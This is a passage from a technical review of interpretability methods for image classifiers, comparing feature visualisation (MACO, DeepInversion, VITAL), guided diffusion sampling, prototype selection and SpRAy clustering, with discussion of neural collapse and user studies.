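Many image generators let the user strengthen the influence of the classifier. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, write the resulting distribution as

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)^s$$

Here *p*(*x* | *c*) comes from a diffusion model conditioned on the class, and *s* is the guidance strength. With *s* = 0, the samples follow the diffusion model alone. Larger values favour images that the classifier assigns to *c* with high probability.

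Stronger guidance can remove a facet that the classifier recognises. Suppose two facets are equally common, and the classifier gives every member of one a probability of 0.99 and every member of the other 0.8. With *s* = 1, the less certain facet makes up 45% of the samples. With *s* = 10 it makes up 11%, and with *s* = 20 only 1.4%.

The ratio of ε₂ to ε₁ in Plug and Play, nominally 100,000, has a similar effect. In the two-cluster example, guidance of that strength would remove most of the lower-scoring half of class A. Both clusters would remain, because their members have the same distribution of scores, but each would lose its members nearest to B.

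Singh and colleagues reversed the guidance, so that the classifier pushes images away from the class it recognises. A second term keeps the images recognisable by raising the class probability of the finished image that the diffusion model predicts at each step. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a stronger reversed push increased recall, the share of real images that have a generated image close to them in network features, but made the generated images less realistic as a group.

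The researchers judged the 256 by 256 pixel images by eye, using two from each of three classes. They noticed that guidance towards the class made the object larger and focused the picture on it. Strong guidance may therefore lose the facets in which the object is small or only part of a scene, such as the fisherman by the water in "fishing reel".

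## Matching the feature statistics of real images

A search or sampler that rewards a high class score can lose facets of the class or drift away from its ordinary members. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) drops the score and searches for an image whose network features are distributed like those of about 50 real photographs of the class. Two earlier methods, MACO and DeepInversion, also match statistics of real images, but they still search for a high class score or probability.

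### Fixing the spectrum

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where the stripes fall. The search in *Feature Visualization* adjusts these waves instead of the pixels and favours the broad ones, so later papers call it the Fourier method. It works less well on vision transformers (ViTs), newer classifiers that process an image as a set of patches. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method's images for a ViT contain far more fine detail than photographs do.

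MACO fixes every Fourier magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases during the search. At each step, it adds a little noise and computes the score on random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average.

The constraint stops the pixel values from growing without limit, because the sum of their squares depends only on the magnitudes. But it is a weak image prior, since an image with the right magnitudes and random phases satisfies it and still looks like cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to draw the features behind a prediction, therefore overstates the constraint's effect when it says that the constraint keeps images within the natural image distribution.

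MACO also has a trade-off between class score and realism. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the average score more than doubled, from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs.

### Statistics stored in the network

Many convolutional classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers keep running averages of every channel's mean and variance, so a trained network carries a rough summary of its training photographs. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this summary in a method called DeepInversion. It starts from noise and minimises the classification error for the chosen classes, plus penalties on the pixels, plus

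$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l - \hat{\mu}_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \hat{\sigma}_l^2 \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the channel means and variances in layer *l* over a batch of generated images. The symbols with hats are the stored values, so the method needs no photographs.

The stored values describe all the classes together, so they suit a large, mixed batch better than a single image. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, a separate network recognised 29.9% of DeepInversion's images when the batch size was 64, but only 4.7% when it was 1. This is probably because a single image of a candle, for example, then has to match the average statistics of all 1,000 classes.

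Yin and colleagues noticed that their images had similar colours and backgrounds. To get more variety, they trained a second network, the student, on the generated images and rewarded new images that the student and the original classifier labelled differently. In the two-cluster example, a student trained only on the right-hand cluster and class B would give the centre of the left-hand cluster a 0.4% probability of belonging to A, while the original classifier would give it a probability close to 100%. The reward would therefore favour the missing facet, and it would fade once the student had learned that facet. On CIFAR-10, adding the reward raised the student's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.3%, compared with 95.4% for the original classifier. A student can also misclassify unnatural images, so the new images do not necessarily show new facets.

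Vision transformers do not use batch normalisation, so *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) computes the means and standard deviations from real images beforehand.

### Sorting the activations

VITAL also uses real images, but it matches the whole distribution of each channel's responses, not just its mean and variance. For each class, Görgün and colleagues take 50 random training photographs and record every channel's responses in five layers, from the first to the last convolutional block. For each channel, they sort each photograph's responses from lowest to highest and average the 50 sorted lists. The search starts from noise and changes the pixels until the image's sorted responses are close to these averages. Mild penalties on total variation and pixel values reduce the remaining noise.

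Suppose a channel has four positions and there are only two photographs, with responses (0, 3, 1, 8) and (4, 0, 1, 1). The sorted lists are (0, 1, 3, 8) and (0, 1, 1, 4), and their average, (0, 1, 2, 6), gives the targets. The current image has responses (7, 6, 0, 8), as it might if the same pattern appeared three times. Its lowest response gets the lowest target, its second lowest gets the second lowest, and so on.

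| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the current image | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Rank, from lowest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The mean squared difference is (25 + 25 + 0 + 4)/4 = 13.5. Reducing it greatly weakens two of the three copies and slightly weakens the strongest one. Activation maximisation favours extra copies because each one can add to the score. Once the ranks are known, the loss is an ordinary squared difference, so backpropagation can pass its gradient to the pixels.

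Matching only the mean and variance of this channel would allow other patterns. The responses (0, 0, 4.5, 4.5) have the same mean as the target list, 2.25, and almost the same variance, but they include two medium responses instead of one strong one.

However, sorting treats each channel separately and discards the positions, so the responses (2, 1, 0, 6) and (6, 0, 1, 2) count as identical. Channels in deep layers respond to whole parts of objects, which restores some of the arrangement, but Görgün and colleagues still report unrealistic structure in their image of a Persian cat and difficulty with complex scenes, such as those with an ambulance.

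In the two-cluster example, the four-ReLU network has one value per channel, so sorting changes nothing. If the only reference is the centre of the right-hand cluster, with features (9, 0, 8, 0), the best match is exactly (3, 2), which no value of λ could produce. Adding the centre of the left-hand cluster as a second reference changes the target to the average, (4.5, 4.5, 8, 0). No input has these features, and the closest matches are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, 2), each halfway between a cluster centre and the dividing line. References from several facets can therefore give VITAL a target that blends those facets.

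### How many images the classifier and CLIP recognise

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each ImageNet class. They then used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to assign a class name to each image. CLIP was not used to make the images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Images | ResNet-50 assigns its own class | CLIP's first choice is right | Right class in CLIP's top five |
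|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |

The classifier assigns most of the Fourier and MACO images to a class other than the one whose score they were meant to maximise. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Both searches raise the target class's score on crops of the image, regardless of the scores of other classes, so another class can easily score highest on the whole image.

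The 29.4% figure for MACO depends on the image resolution and the network. It fell to 2.1% at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and was 66.1% on another network, ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues had earlier made MACO images from a ResNetV2 and found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of them. The two papers used different networks and settings, which may explain much of the gap.

VITAL's 99.9% accuracy follows almost directly from its design. ResNet-50 averages each channel in its last block over all positions, then computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. Sorting a channel's values does not change their average, so if the image matched its target in that block perfectly, its score for every class would equal the average score of the 50 photographs. The high accuracy therefore confirms little more than that the matching worked.

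CLIP's classifications are better evidence because CLIP is a separate network with different training. Yin and colleagues found that four other ImageNet classifiers recognised 80% to 94% of DeepInversion's images, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% of the DeepInversion images in the later test. Networks trained on the same photographs may respond to the same patterns, including some that other networks do not recognise, as the fooling images of 2014 also suggested.

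Even a recognisable image may not be typical of its class. When Görgün and colleagues applied VITAL to the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2% of the generated images, compared with 64.8% of the real photographs. Photographs include awkward angles and cluttered backgrounds, so generated images that are easier to recognise may be more stereotyped than ordinary members of the class.

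### Among photographs of dogs

Görgün and colleagues also compared generated images of five dog breeds with real photographs by plotting their features from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer with t-SNE. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier and MACO images gathered at a single point away from all of them. DeepInversion's images fell in the right clusters, although a viewer could hardly recognise a dog in them. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters.

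The plot is consistent with the other evidence that score-maximising images are atypical. Its details are less reliable, because t-SNE can draw distant outliers inside a cluster. VITAL's position is also unsurprising, since VITAL matches channel averages, which are the features in this layer.

The average of 50 independent photographs lies about seven times closer to the centre of the class than a single photograph typically does (the square root of 50 is 7.1). A perfect VITAL image would therefore be unusually close to the centre in these features.

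A norm penalty pulls irrelevant coordinates to zero, but VITAL does not. If the "channel" were the pixels of an image and the reference images were random noise, the average sorted list would keep the full bell-shaped spread of values. The search would then end with noise of about the right norm rather than a blank grey square.

### Two user studies

People may not understand images that a network scores highly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside an image generator, relies on visual comparison because no measure of human interpretability is generally accepted. Görgün and colleagues assessed interpretability by asking people directly.

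The first study had 58 participants and three parts. In the first part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images fitted ten class names, and VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the second part, they rated how well images for hidden units matched photographs that strongly activate those units. VITAL again did much better than MACO, but VITAL builds its images for hidden units from such photographs, so some resemblance is inevitable.

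In the third part, which was the hardest to pass by chance, participants described an unlabelled image in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. This is good evidence that people can tell what VITAL's images depict.

The second study, with 42 people, tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. It used Zimmermann and colleagues' task with partly covered photographs.

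| Method | Right answers, class scores | Right answers, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The class part of the study covered only four classes. Its percentages correspond to 42, 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, and a lead of three or four answers is weak evidence. The questions also seem to have been easy, and no group answered them without images, so the study doesn't show how much any method helped.

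Fel and colleagues did include such a group when they gave the same kind of task, using class scores, to 174 people. Participants who saw MACO images did better than those who saw Fourier images, and those who saw Fourier images did not do significantly better than those who saw none.

### Ten clusters per class

The VITAL images described so far each summarise a random selection of photographs from the whole class. To show facets, Görgün and colleagues divided all the training photographs of each of three ImageNet classes into ten clusters. They made one image per cluster, using the 50 photographs nearest the cluster's centre as references. The cluster therefore determines the target throughout the search, whereas the 2016 clustering algorithm used a cluster only to choose the starting image.

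This should prevent the drift that turned stuffed peppers into whole ones. In the two-cluster example, if the references come only from the left-hand cluster, VITAL's best match is (−3, 2), no matter how rare that facet is.

Görgün and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the diversity within a class, based on a t-SNE plot in which the images are spread over each class instead of gathering in one place. The plot is weak evidence for this, because an image that matches the average features of a cluster is almost bound to land near that cluster. They give no distances, no recognition rates for individual clusters and no test of whether people could match an image to its cluster. They also don't explain why each class should have ten facets. A useful control would be to divide the photographs into ten groups at random. The resulting images should all land near the centre of the class,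 and any differences between them would show how much variety comes from chance.

They also separated the meanings of four hidden channels by clustering the image patches that activate each one. One channel responds to both abaci and bell peppers, and VITAL produced a separate picture of each. These examples are easier to judge than the ten clusters because the two meanings are so different, but we can't tell from four hand-picked channels how often the separation works.

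### The classifier or the reference images

VITAL works from photographs, so its images may show what the photographs look like more than how the classifier decides. Görgün and colleagues provide evidence on this by adding photographs from outside the class to the references for ResNet-50.

| Outside images added | ResNet-50 assigns the intended class | CLIP's first choice is right |
|---|---|---|
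| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The classifier was the same in every row, so the fall in CLIP's recognition must come from the references. ResNet-50's own labels barely changed because the correct photographs outweighed the wrong ones in the average. Suppose photographs score an average of 20 for their own class and 5 for any other. Adding 20 photographs from one other class to the 50 correct ones gives an average of 15.7 for the intended class and 9.3 for the other, so the label stays the same even though more than a quarter of the references are wrong.

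Replacing the training photographs with new ones from the same classes had a smaller effect, lowering CLIP's recognition from 66.6% to 61.6%. The method therefore needs suitable photographs of the class, but they don't have to be the original training images.

The number of reference photographs also matters. CLIP recognised 57.6% of the images made with only 5 photographs, and this share rose until levelling off at about 50. The Fréchet Inception Distance also rose, from 40.3 with 5 photographs to 58.8 with 50, so the images as a group became less like real ones. Averaging over more photographs could explain both changes, because it strengthens the features they share and removes those particular to each one.

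The strongest reason for doubt is that VITAL's standard objective for classes matches features up to the last block and never uses the weights that turn those features into class scores. Setting all the "bell pepper" weights to zero would not change the bell pepper images. In the two-cluster example, suppose the final weights made the class score independent of the first coordinate, the colour of the pepper, while the classifier's hidden units still responded to it. References from the right-hand cluster would still give (3, 2), a red pepper.

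VITAL's images may also fall outside the class region. If a cluster consisted of wild dogs labelled "ostrich", VITAL would probably produce images of wild dogs, whereas the 2016 searches turned such starting images into ostriches. A user would have to compute the class score to check whether the classifier assigns the result to the class.

An optional version of VITAL does use the final weights. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from a chosen output, dividing it among the features that contributed to it. VITAL then multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this version's image showed mainly the cap and its colour, while the standard version's also showed the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand the images and how faithful the images are to the network's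 reasoning. They used the standard version for the class images in the main comparison, so those results apply to the more understandable images.

The standard images still depend on the network, since they preserve only what its features record about the photographs. They show what members of a class usually look like, as the network represents them, so VITAL's better results do not mean that it better identifies what raises the score most.

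### Successors in 2026

*Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (2026) extends DeepInversion, which loses the relationships between features. It keeps the classification error and the stored means and variances, and adds a model of how features vary together, so that patterns that usually occur together in real images also tend to do so in generated ones. The example images, generated from a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer, have clearer outlines and more consistent textures than images made without this addition. The method is intended to help a network learn new classes without forgetting old ones, not to display facets.

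Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to sampling. They group VITAL with activation maximisation and object that such searches return a single, atypical peak. VITAL doesn't maximise an activation, so the grouping is loose, but it does return one best match per set of references. Their alternative is to sample from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

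where *p*(*x*) comes from a diffusion model, *s*(*x*) is the activation of interest and β sets how strongly it counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The closest match to the real images can still be far from them. If *s* is class A's score in the two-cluster example and β is 1, nearly all the samples fall around (6, 6) and (−6, 6). Both facets are still present with their natural spread, but each is 5 away from its real centre. With β = 0.1, the clusters move by only 0.5, and about nine in ten samples belong to A. The choice of β therefore matters in much the same way as the choice of λ did.

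In their main test, Zhou and colleagues made images for 100 features inside DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled images. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with VITAL or test it on classes. They acknowledge that a model of natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

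## Showing clusters of real examples

VITAL needs about 50 photographs to make one picture. A simpler option is to show some of the photographs themselves. A real photograph can't be atypical in the way that a maximising input often is, because it came from the data source. But an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, and few people will look through them all. The problem is to choose a handful that shows every facet, preferably the facets that matter to the classifier.

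### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) describes a method for choosing two kinds of real input: prototypes, which together resemble the data as closely as possible, and criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly.

The method needs a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), which measures how similar two inputs are. The distance between the data and a set of prototypes is then the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

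$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean}_{x,x'} k(x,x') - 2 \operatorname{mean}_{x,s} k(x,s) + \operatorname{mean}_{s,s'} k(s,s')$$

Here *x* and *x′* range over the data, and *s* and *s′* over the prototypes. The middle term favours prototypes that are similar to many inputs, and the last term discourages prototypes that are similar to one another. The last term works like a diversity term, but it can't produce unnatural images because every prototype is a real input.

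To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function:

$$w(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{x'} k(x,x') - \operatorname{mean}_{s} k(x,s)$$

This is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. The criticisms are inputs where it is far from zero.

Suppose a class has 60 photographs of red peppers, 30 of green peppers and 10 of stuffed peppers, and *k* is 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The squared discrepancy is then the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the photographs and its share of the prototypes.

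| Three prototypes | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Three red | 0.260 |
| One red, one green, one stuffed | 0.127 |
| Two red, one green | 0.016 |

The best set of three leaves out the stuffed peppers. The witness function is then −0.07 for red peppers, −0.03 for green ones and 0.10 for stuffed ones, so the first criticism would be a stuffed pepper. The search from clustered starting images also missed this facet.

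Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so the method adds one prototype at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the discrepancy most. For suitable kernels, this achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction. Kim and colleagues also reward variety among the criticisms, because they might otherwise all be stuffed peppers.

The user sets the number of prototypes and criticisms, and the kernel determines which examples count as similar. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues compared photographs by features from a neural network. With a kernel that compared pixels, the method would summarise the photographs without revealing anything about a classifier. Even with a classifier's own features, the method never uses the class score, so it can separate red peppers from green ones when the score doesn't depend on colour. Kim and colleagues left kernels that depend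 on the model being explained to later work.

Labelling each new handwritten digit by its nearest prototype gave accuracy competitive with that of existing methods. In a pilot study, people assigned a new image to one of two groups after seeing either all the images in each group, only the prototypes, the prototypes with criticisms, or a random selection. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the study is weak evidence that criticisms help.

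### Grouping photographs by what the classifier used

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, group photographs by the areas that contributed to the class score. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, which the optional version of VITAL also uses. This technique passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. If unit *i* contributes $z_{ij}$ to the input of unit *j*, its relevance is

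$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Each unit's relevance goes to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the class score, and displaying them as an image gives a relevance map.

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20.
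3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting graph to estimate how many groups there are, and assign each map to a group.

The eigenvalues belong to a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. For any list *v* that assigns one number to each map,

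$$v^{\top} L v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if *v* is constant within each connected group of maps. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate groups.

Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the extra eigenvalues are small instead of zero. For example, four maps in two linked pairs, with no link between the pairs, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The large gap after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups.

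Unlike k-means with a fixed *k*, this method can indicate that a class has only one group. But the gap between eigenvalues disappears if the groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew points from four bell-shaped distributions whose centres were 2 apart. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was clear when the standard deviation was 0.4, but there was no clear gap when it was 0.8.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

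Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs containing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges in different parts of an image and computes a weighted sum. Their average precisions on horses were almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

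For the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" maps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. The researchers describe four groups:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions
- a source tag in upright photographs
- a source tag in wide photographs

The source tag, a line of copyright text, appears near the bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Many of these came from a single online collection of horse pictures. The dataset had served as a standard benchmark for years without anyone noticing the problem.

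The tag accounts for two of the four groups, probably because it ends up in different places when the method resizes upright and wide photographs to the same shape. The number of groups therefore doesn't exactly match the number of cues the classifier uses. The largest gap came after the first eigenvalue for both the neural network's maps and the photographs themselves. This indicates a single group in each case, so clustering the photographs alone would not have revealed the tag.

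When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they added the tag to it.

These edits are stronger evidence than the groups. Photographs from one collection may share a style, a setting or a type of camera as well as a tag, and a group of similar relevance maps can't rule out all of these causes. The maps also depend on the rule for dividing up the score. Removing the tag leaves the horse, the setting and the style unchanged. Adding it to the car shows that the tag can produce the label without a horse.

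The neural network's success at finding horses also seemed to depend on whether the photograph contained a hurdle, but this association may be misleading. The network's relevance maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, so the hurdle may matter only because horses in mid-jump look different. Removing the hurdle from those photographs would test this more directly.

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected the maps by eye. The network takes square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and one group of "aeroplane" maps highlighted the padding. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

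Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, ran a similar test with a cue they planted themselves. They trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, adding a red patch to most cats and a blue patch to most dogs. They then clustered the activations in four layers and grouped images that passed through the same sequence of clusters. The largest group had 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed a dog.

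Because colour and animal are so closely matched, the group alone gives little indication of which one the network used. The only clue is the presence of about 50 cats with blue patches. Randomising the patch colours showed much more clearly that the network used colour, because accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their clusters as statistical correlations, not causal evidence.

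### Relevance in the hidden layers

A relevance map shows how much each part of an input contributed to the score, but not what that part contained. In the two-cluster example, the four-ReLU network gives a score of 11.81 at (3, 2), the centre of the right-hand cluster. Relevance propagation assigns 6.25 of this to the first coordinate, colour, and 5.56 to the second, shape. The division is the same at (−3, 2), the centre of the left-hand cluster. SpRAy would therefore put the centres of the red and green clusters in one group, although different units respond to them.

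The relevances of the hidden units separate the facets. They are (6.25, 0, 5.56, 0) on the right and (0, 6.25, 5.56, 0) on the left. If the score for class A were 4$x_2$, which doesn't depend on colour, the relevances would be (0, 0, 8, 0) on both sides, even if the hidden units still responded to colour. Clustering the activations would then still show two groups, but clustering the relevances would show one. Clustering the relevances therefore addresses the concern that clusters of network features may reflect differences that don't affect the class score.

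Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, cluster the relevances of hidden units in this way. They describe each class *c* by a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p_c(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

where ν is the list of relevances for one photograph, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the centre and spread of group *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class. Each centre serves as a prototype, which they illustrate with the training photograph closest to it. The user chooses the number of groups. For eight kinds of cat, relevances separated the classes more clearly than activations did in a two-dimensional plot.

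Some of the prototypes for ImageNet classes look like ordinary facets, such as different types of hen or different habitats for "ice bear". Others reveal problems with the labels. One prototype for "tiger cat" shows tigers, one for "passenger car" shows buses, and one for "lacewing", an insect, shows leopard lacewing butterflies. Other prototypes show cats in boxes, dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences.

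A maximising input would probably not reveal such mistakes, since a picture of a tiger for "tiger cat" could seem reasonable. A whole group of tiger photographs makes a labelling error the obvious explanation. However, the fences and tennis balls are only candidates for what the classifier relies on, and someone would have to edit the photographs to confirm them, as with the source tag.

Several recent methods also give more than one explanation per class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) maps a class's images so that those with similar concept importances are close together. It measures how common each concept is in the class and how reliably that concept leads to a correct prediction. Its "lemon" map includes images misclassified as lemons and shows which strategies led the classifier to that label.

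*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) uses up to 60 images that the model assigns to a class and weights their activations by how much each position supports the class. It summarises the result as six prototypes, regardless of how many facets the class has.

*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) classifies images using the prototypes. It groups each class's training features with k-means and gives a new image the label of the nearest group centre. The prototypes therefore affect the labels, although this classifier may not always agree with the original one. Every class again gets the same number of prototypes.

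### Facets after neural collapse

Clustering a class's features works only if the network keeps the class's members apart, and training may discourage this. When training continues after a network stops making errors on the training images, its last-layer features for each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved a version of this for a three-layer network with very wide hidden layers. If the training error is small and its gradient is close to zero, the features within each class must have nearly zero variation.

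If red and green peppers had exactly the same features, clustering could not separate them. But even small differences can form distinct clusters. The silhouette score depends only on the ratio of the distances between and within groups, so it doesn't change if training shrinks every distance a thousandfold.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but the two original classes within each cluster remained separate even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

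To measure how much information remained, the researchers plotted each merged class with t-SNE and divided it into two groups with k-means. They trained a linear classifier on the features, using the recovered groups as labels. It correctly sorted more than 93% of new images into the ten original classes, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. This is strong evidence that collapse doesn't necessarily erase subclasses, although the researchers chose the number of groups in advance.

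Aeroplanes and dogs are also much less alike than red and green peppers. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural groupings in CIFAR-100, more similar subclasses mixed, such as bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. The structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

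Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained more than 500 networks with different settings and measured how well each one separated subclasses that shared a label. On CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes, the overall variation within a class fell sharply in the last hidden layer, but measures based on relative distances between subclasses did not. Networks that separated subclasses better also tended to classify new images more accurately, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.73. This suggests that separating subclasses may help a network generalise, but doesn't prove it.

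Both experiments suggest using relative distances within a class, or clustering an earlier layer. They also support the concern that features can preserve distinctions with little effect on the class score, since Yang and colleagues' network kept aeroplanes and dogs apart even though there was no reason to score them differently.

### Tests with people

People may learn more about a network from real photographs than from synthetic images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this for hidden units in Inception-V1. Each participant saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either photographs from ImageNet or images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the main experiment, nine references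 activated the unit strongly and nine activated it weakly or negatively.

The ten participants in this experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap for the same arrangement was wider, at 91% against 72%. Experts did no better than other participants, and results were similar for randomly chosen units and for units that looked especially easy to interpret.

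The task may favour photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how networks respond to natural images. They also acknowledge that the task was limited because each pair contained one photograph with very high activation and one with very low activation. A participant could often succeed by matching the general appearance of the references, without knowing which part of the photograph mattered.

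Zimmermann and colleagues removed much of this advantage by asking people to compare two partly covered copies of the same photograph.

| Task | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 18 references | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | 73% | 65% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

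The study with covered copies recruited 323 people online, and each condition used responses from 50 people who passed the quality checks. Photographs had no advantage in this study. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

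Together, the two studies suggest that photographs make it easier to recognise what a unit responds to, but not easier to identify which part of an image causes the response. Both tested hidden units, not whole classes. VITAL's user studies included class scores, but they compared methods of making synthetic images. People also know what a bell pepper is without seeing any references, so a useful test for classes would have to ask about something less obvious, such as which of two peppers gets the higher score.

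Neither study tested clusters. The photographs were among those that activated the unit most, and for a unit with several facets, they could all have shown the same facet. Borowski and colleagues found that units with varied references tended to be difficult, so it is worth testing whether grouping the references would help.

### What photographs leave out

A set of examples can show only what is in the dataset. If every photograph of a boat includes water, no selection of them can show whether the classifier relies on the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this with a picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and labelled the picture "aeroplane", while the neural network still responded to the outline of the ship.

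Photographs also contain features irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Relevance maps and edited images can narrow down the possible causes, but someone first has to notice a pattern worth testing. This is hardest when the pattern is not an object, because viewers naturally look for an object that the photographs share and may overlook their composition.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* gives a good example from a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that other researchers had adapted to produce many artistic styles. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The images that most strongly activated one of these features, number 9984, had no object or texture in common, so someone looking at them might have concluded that the feature had no clear meaning.

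The optimised images for this feature showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. This pattern appeared from different random starts and at different stages of generation. When the researchers looked at the examples again, they saw that all of them were arranged along the same diagonal.

Here the synthetic image suggested an explanation that had been hard to see in the examples, and the examples then supported it. But the optimised images produced activations between about 7 and 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. The search also produced only noise unless it started from an image that the generator had made with the same feature turned up. Those starting images already contained strokes, so some of the pattern may have come from them. Mirroring the example images would be a simple test, because it reverses the diagonal and leaves the objects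 and colours unchanged. If the feature responds to the diagonal, its activation should fall.
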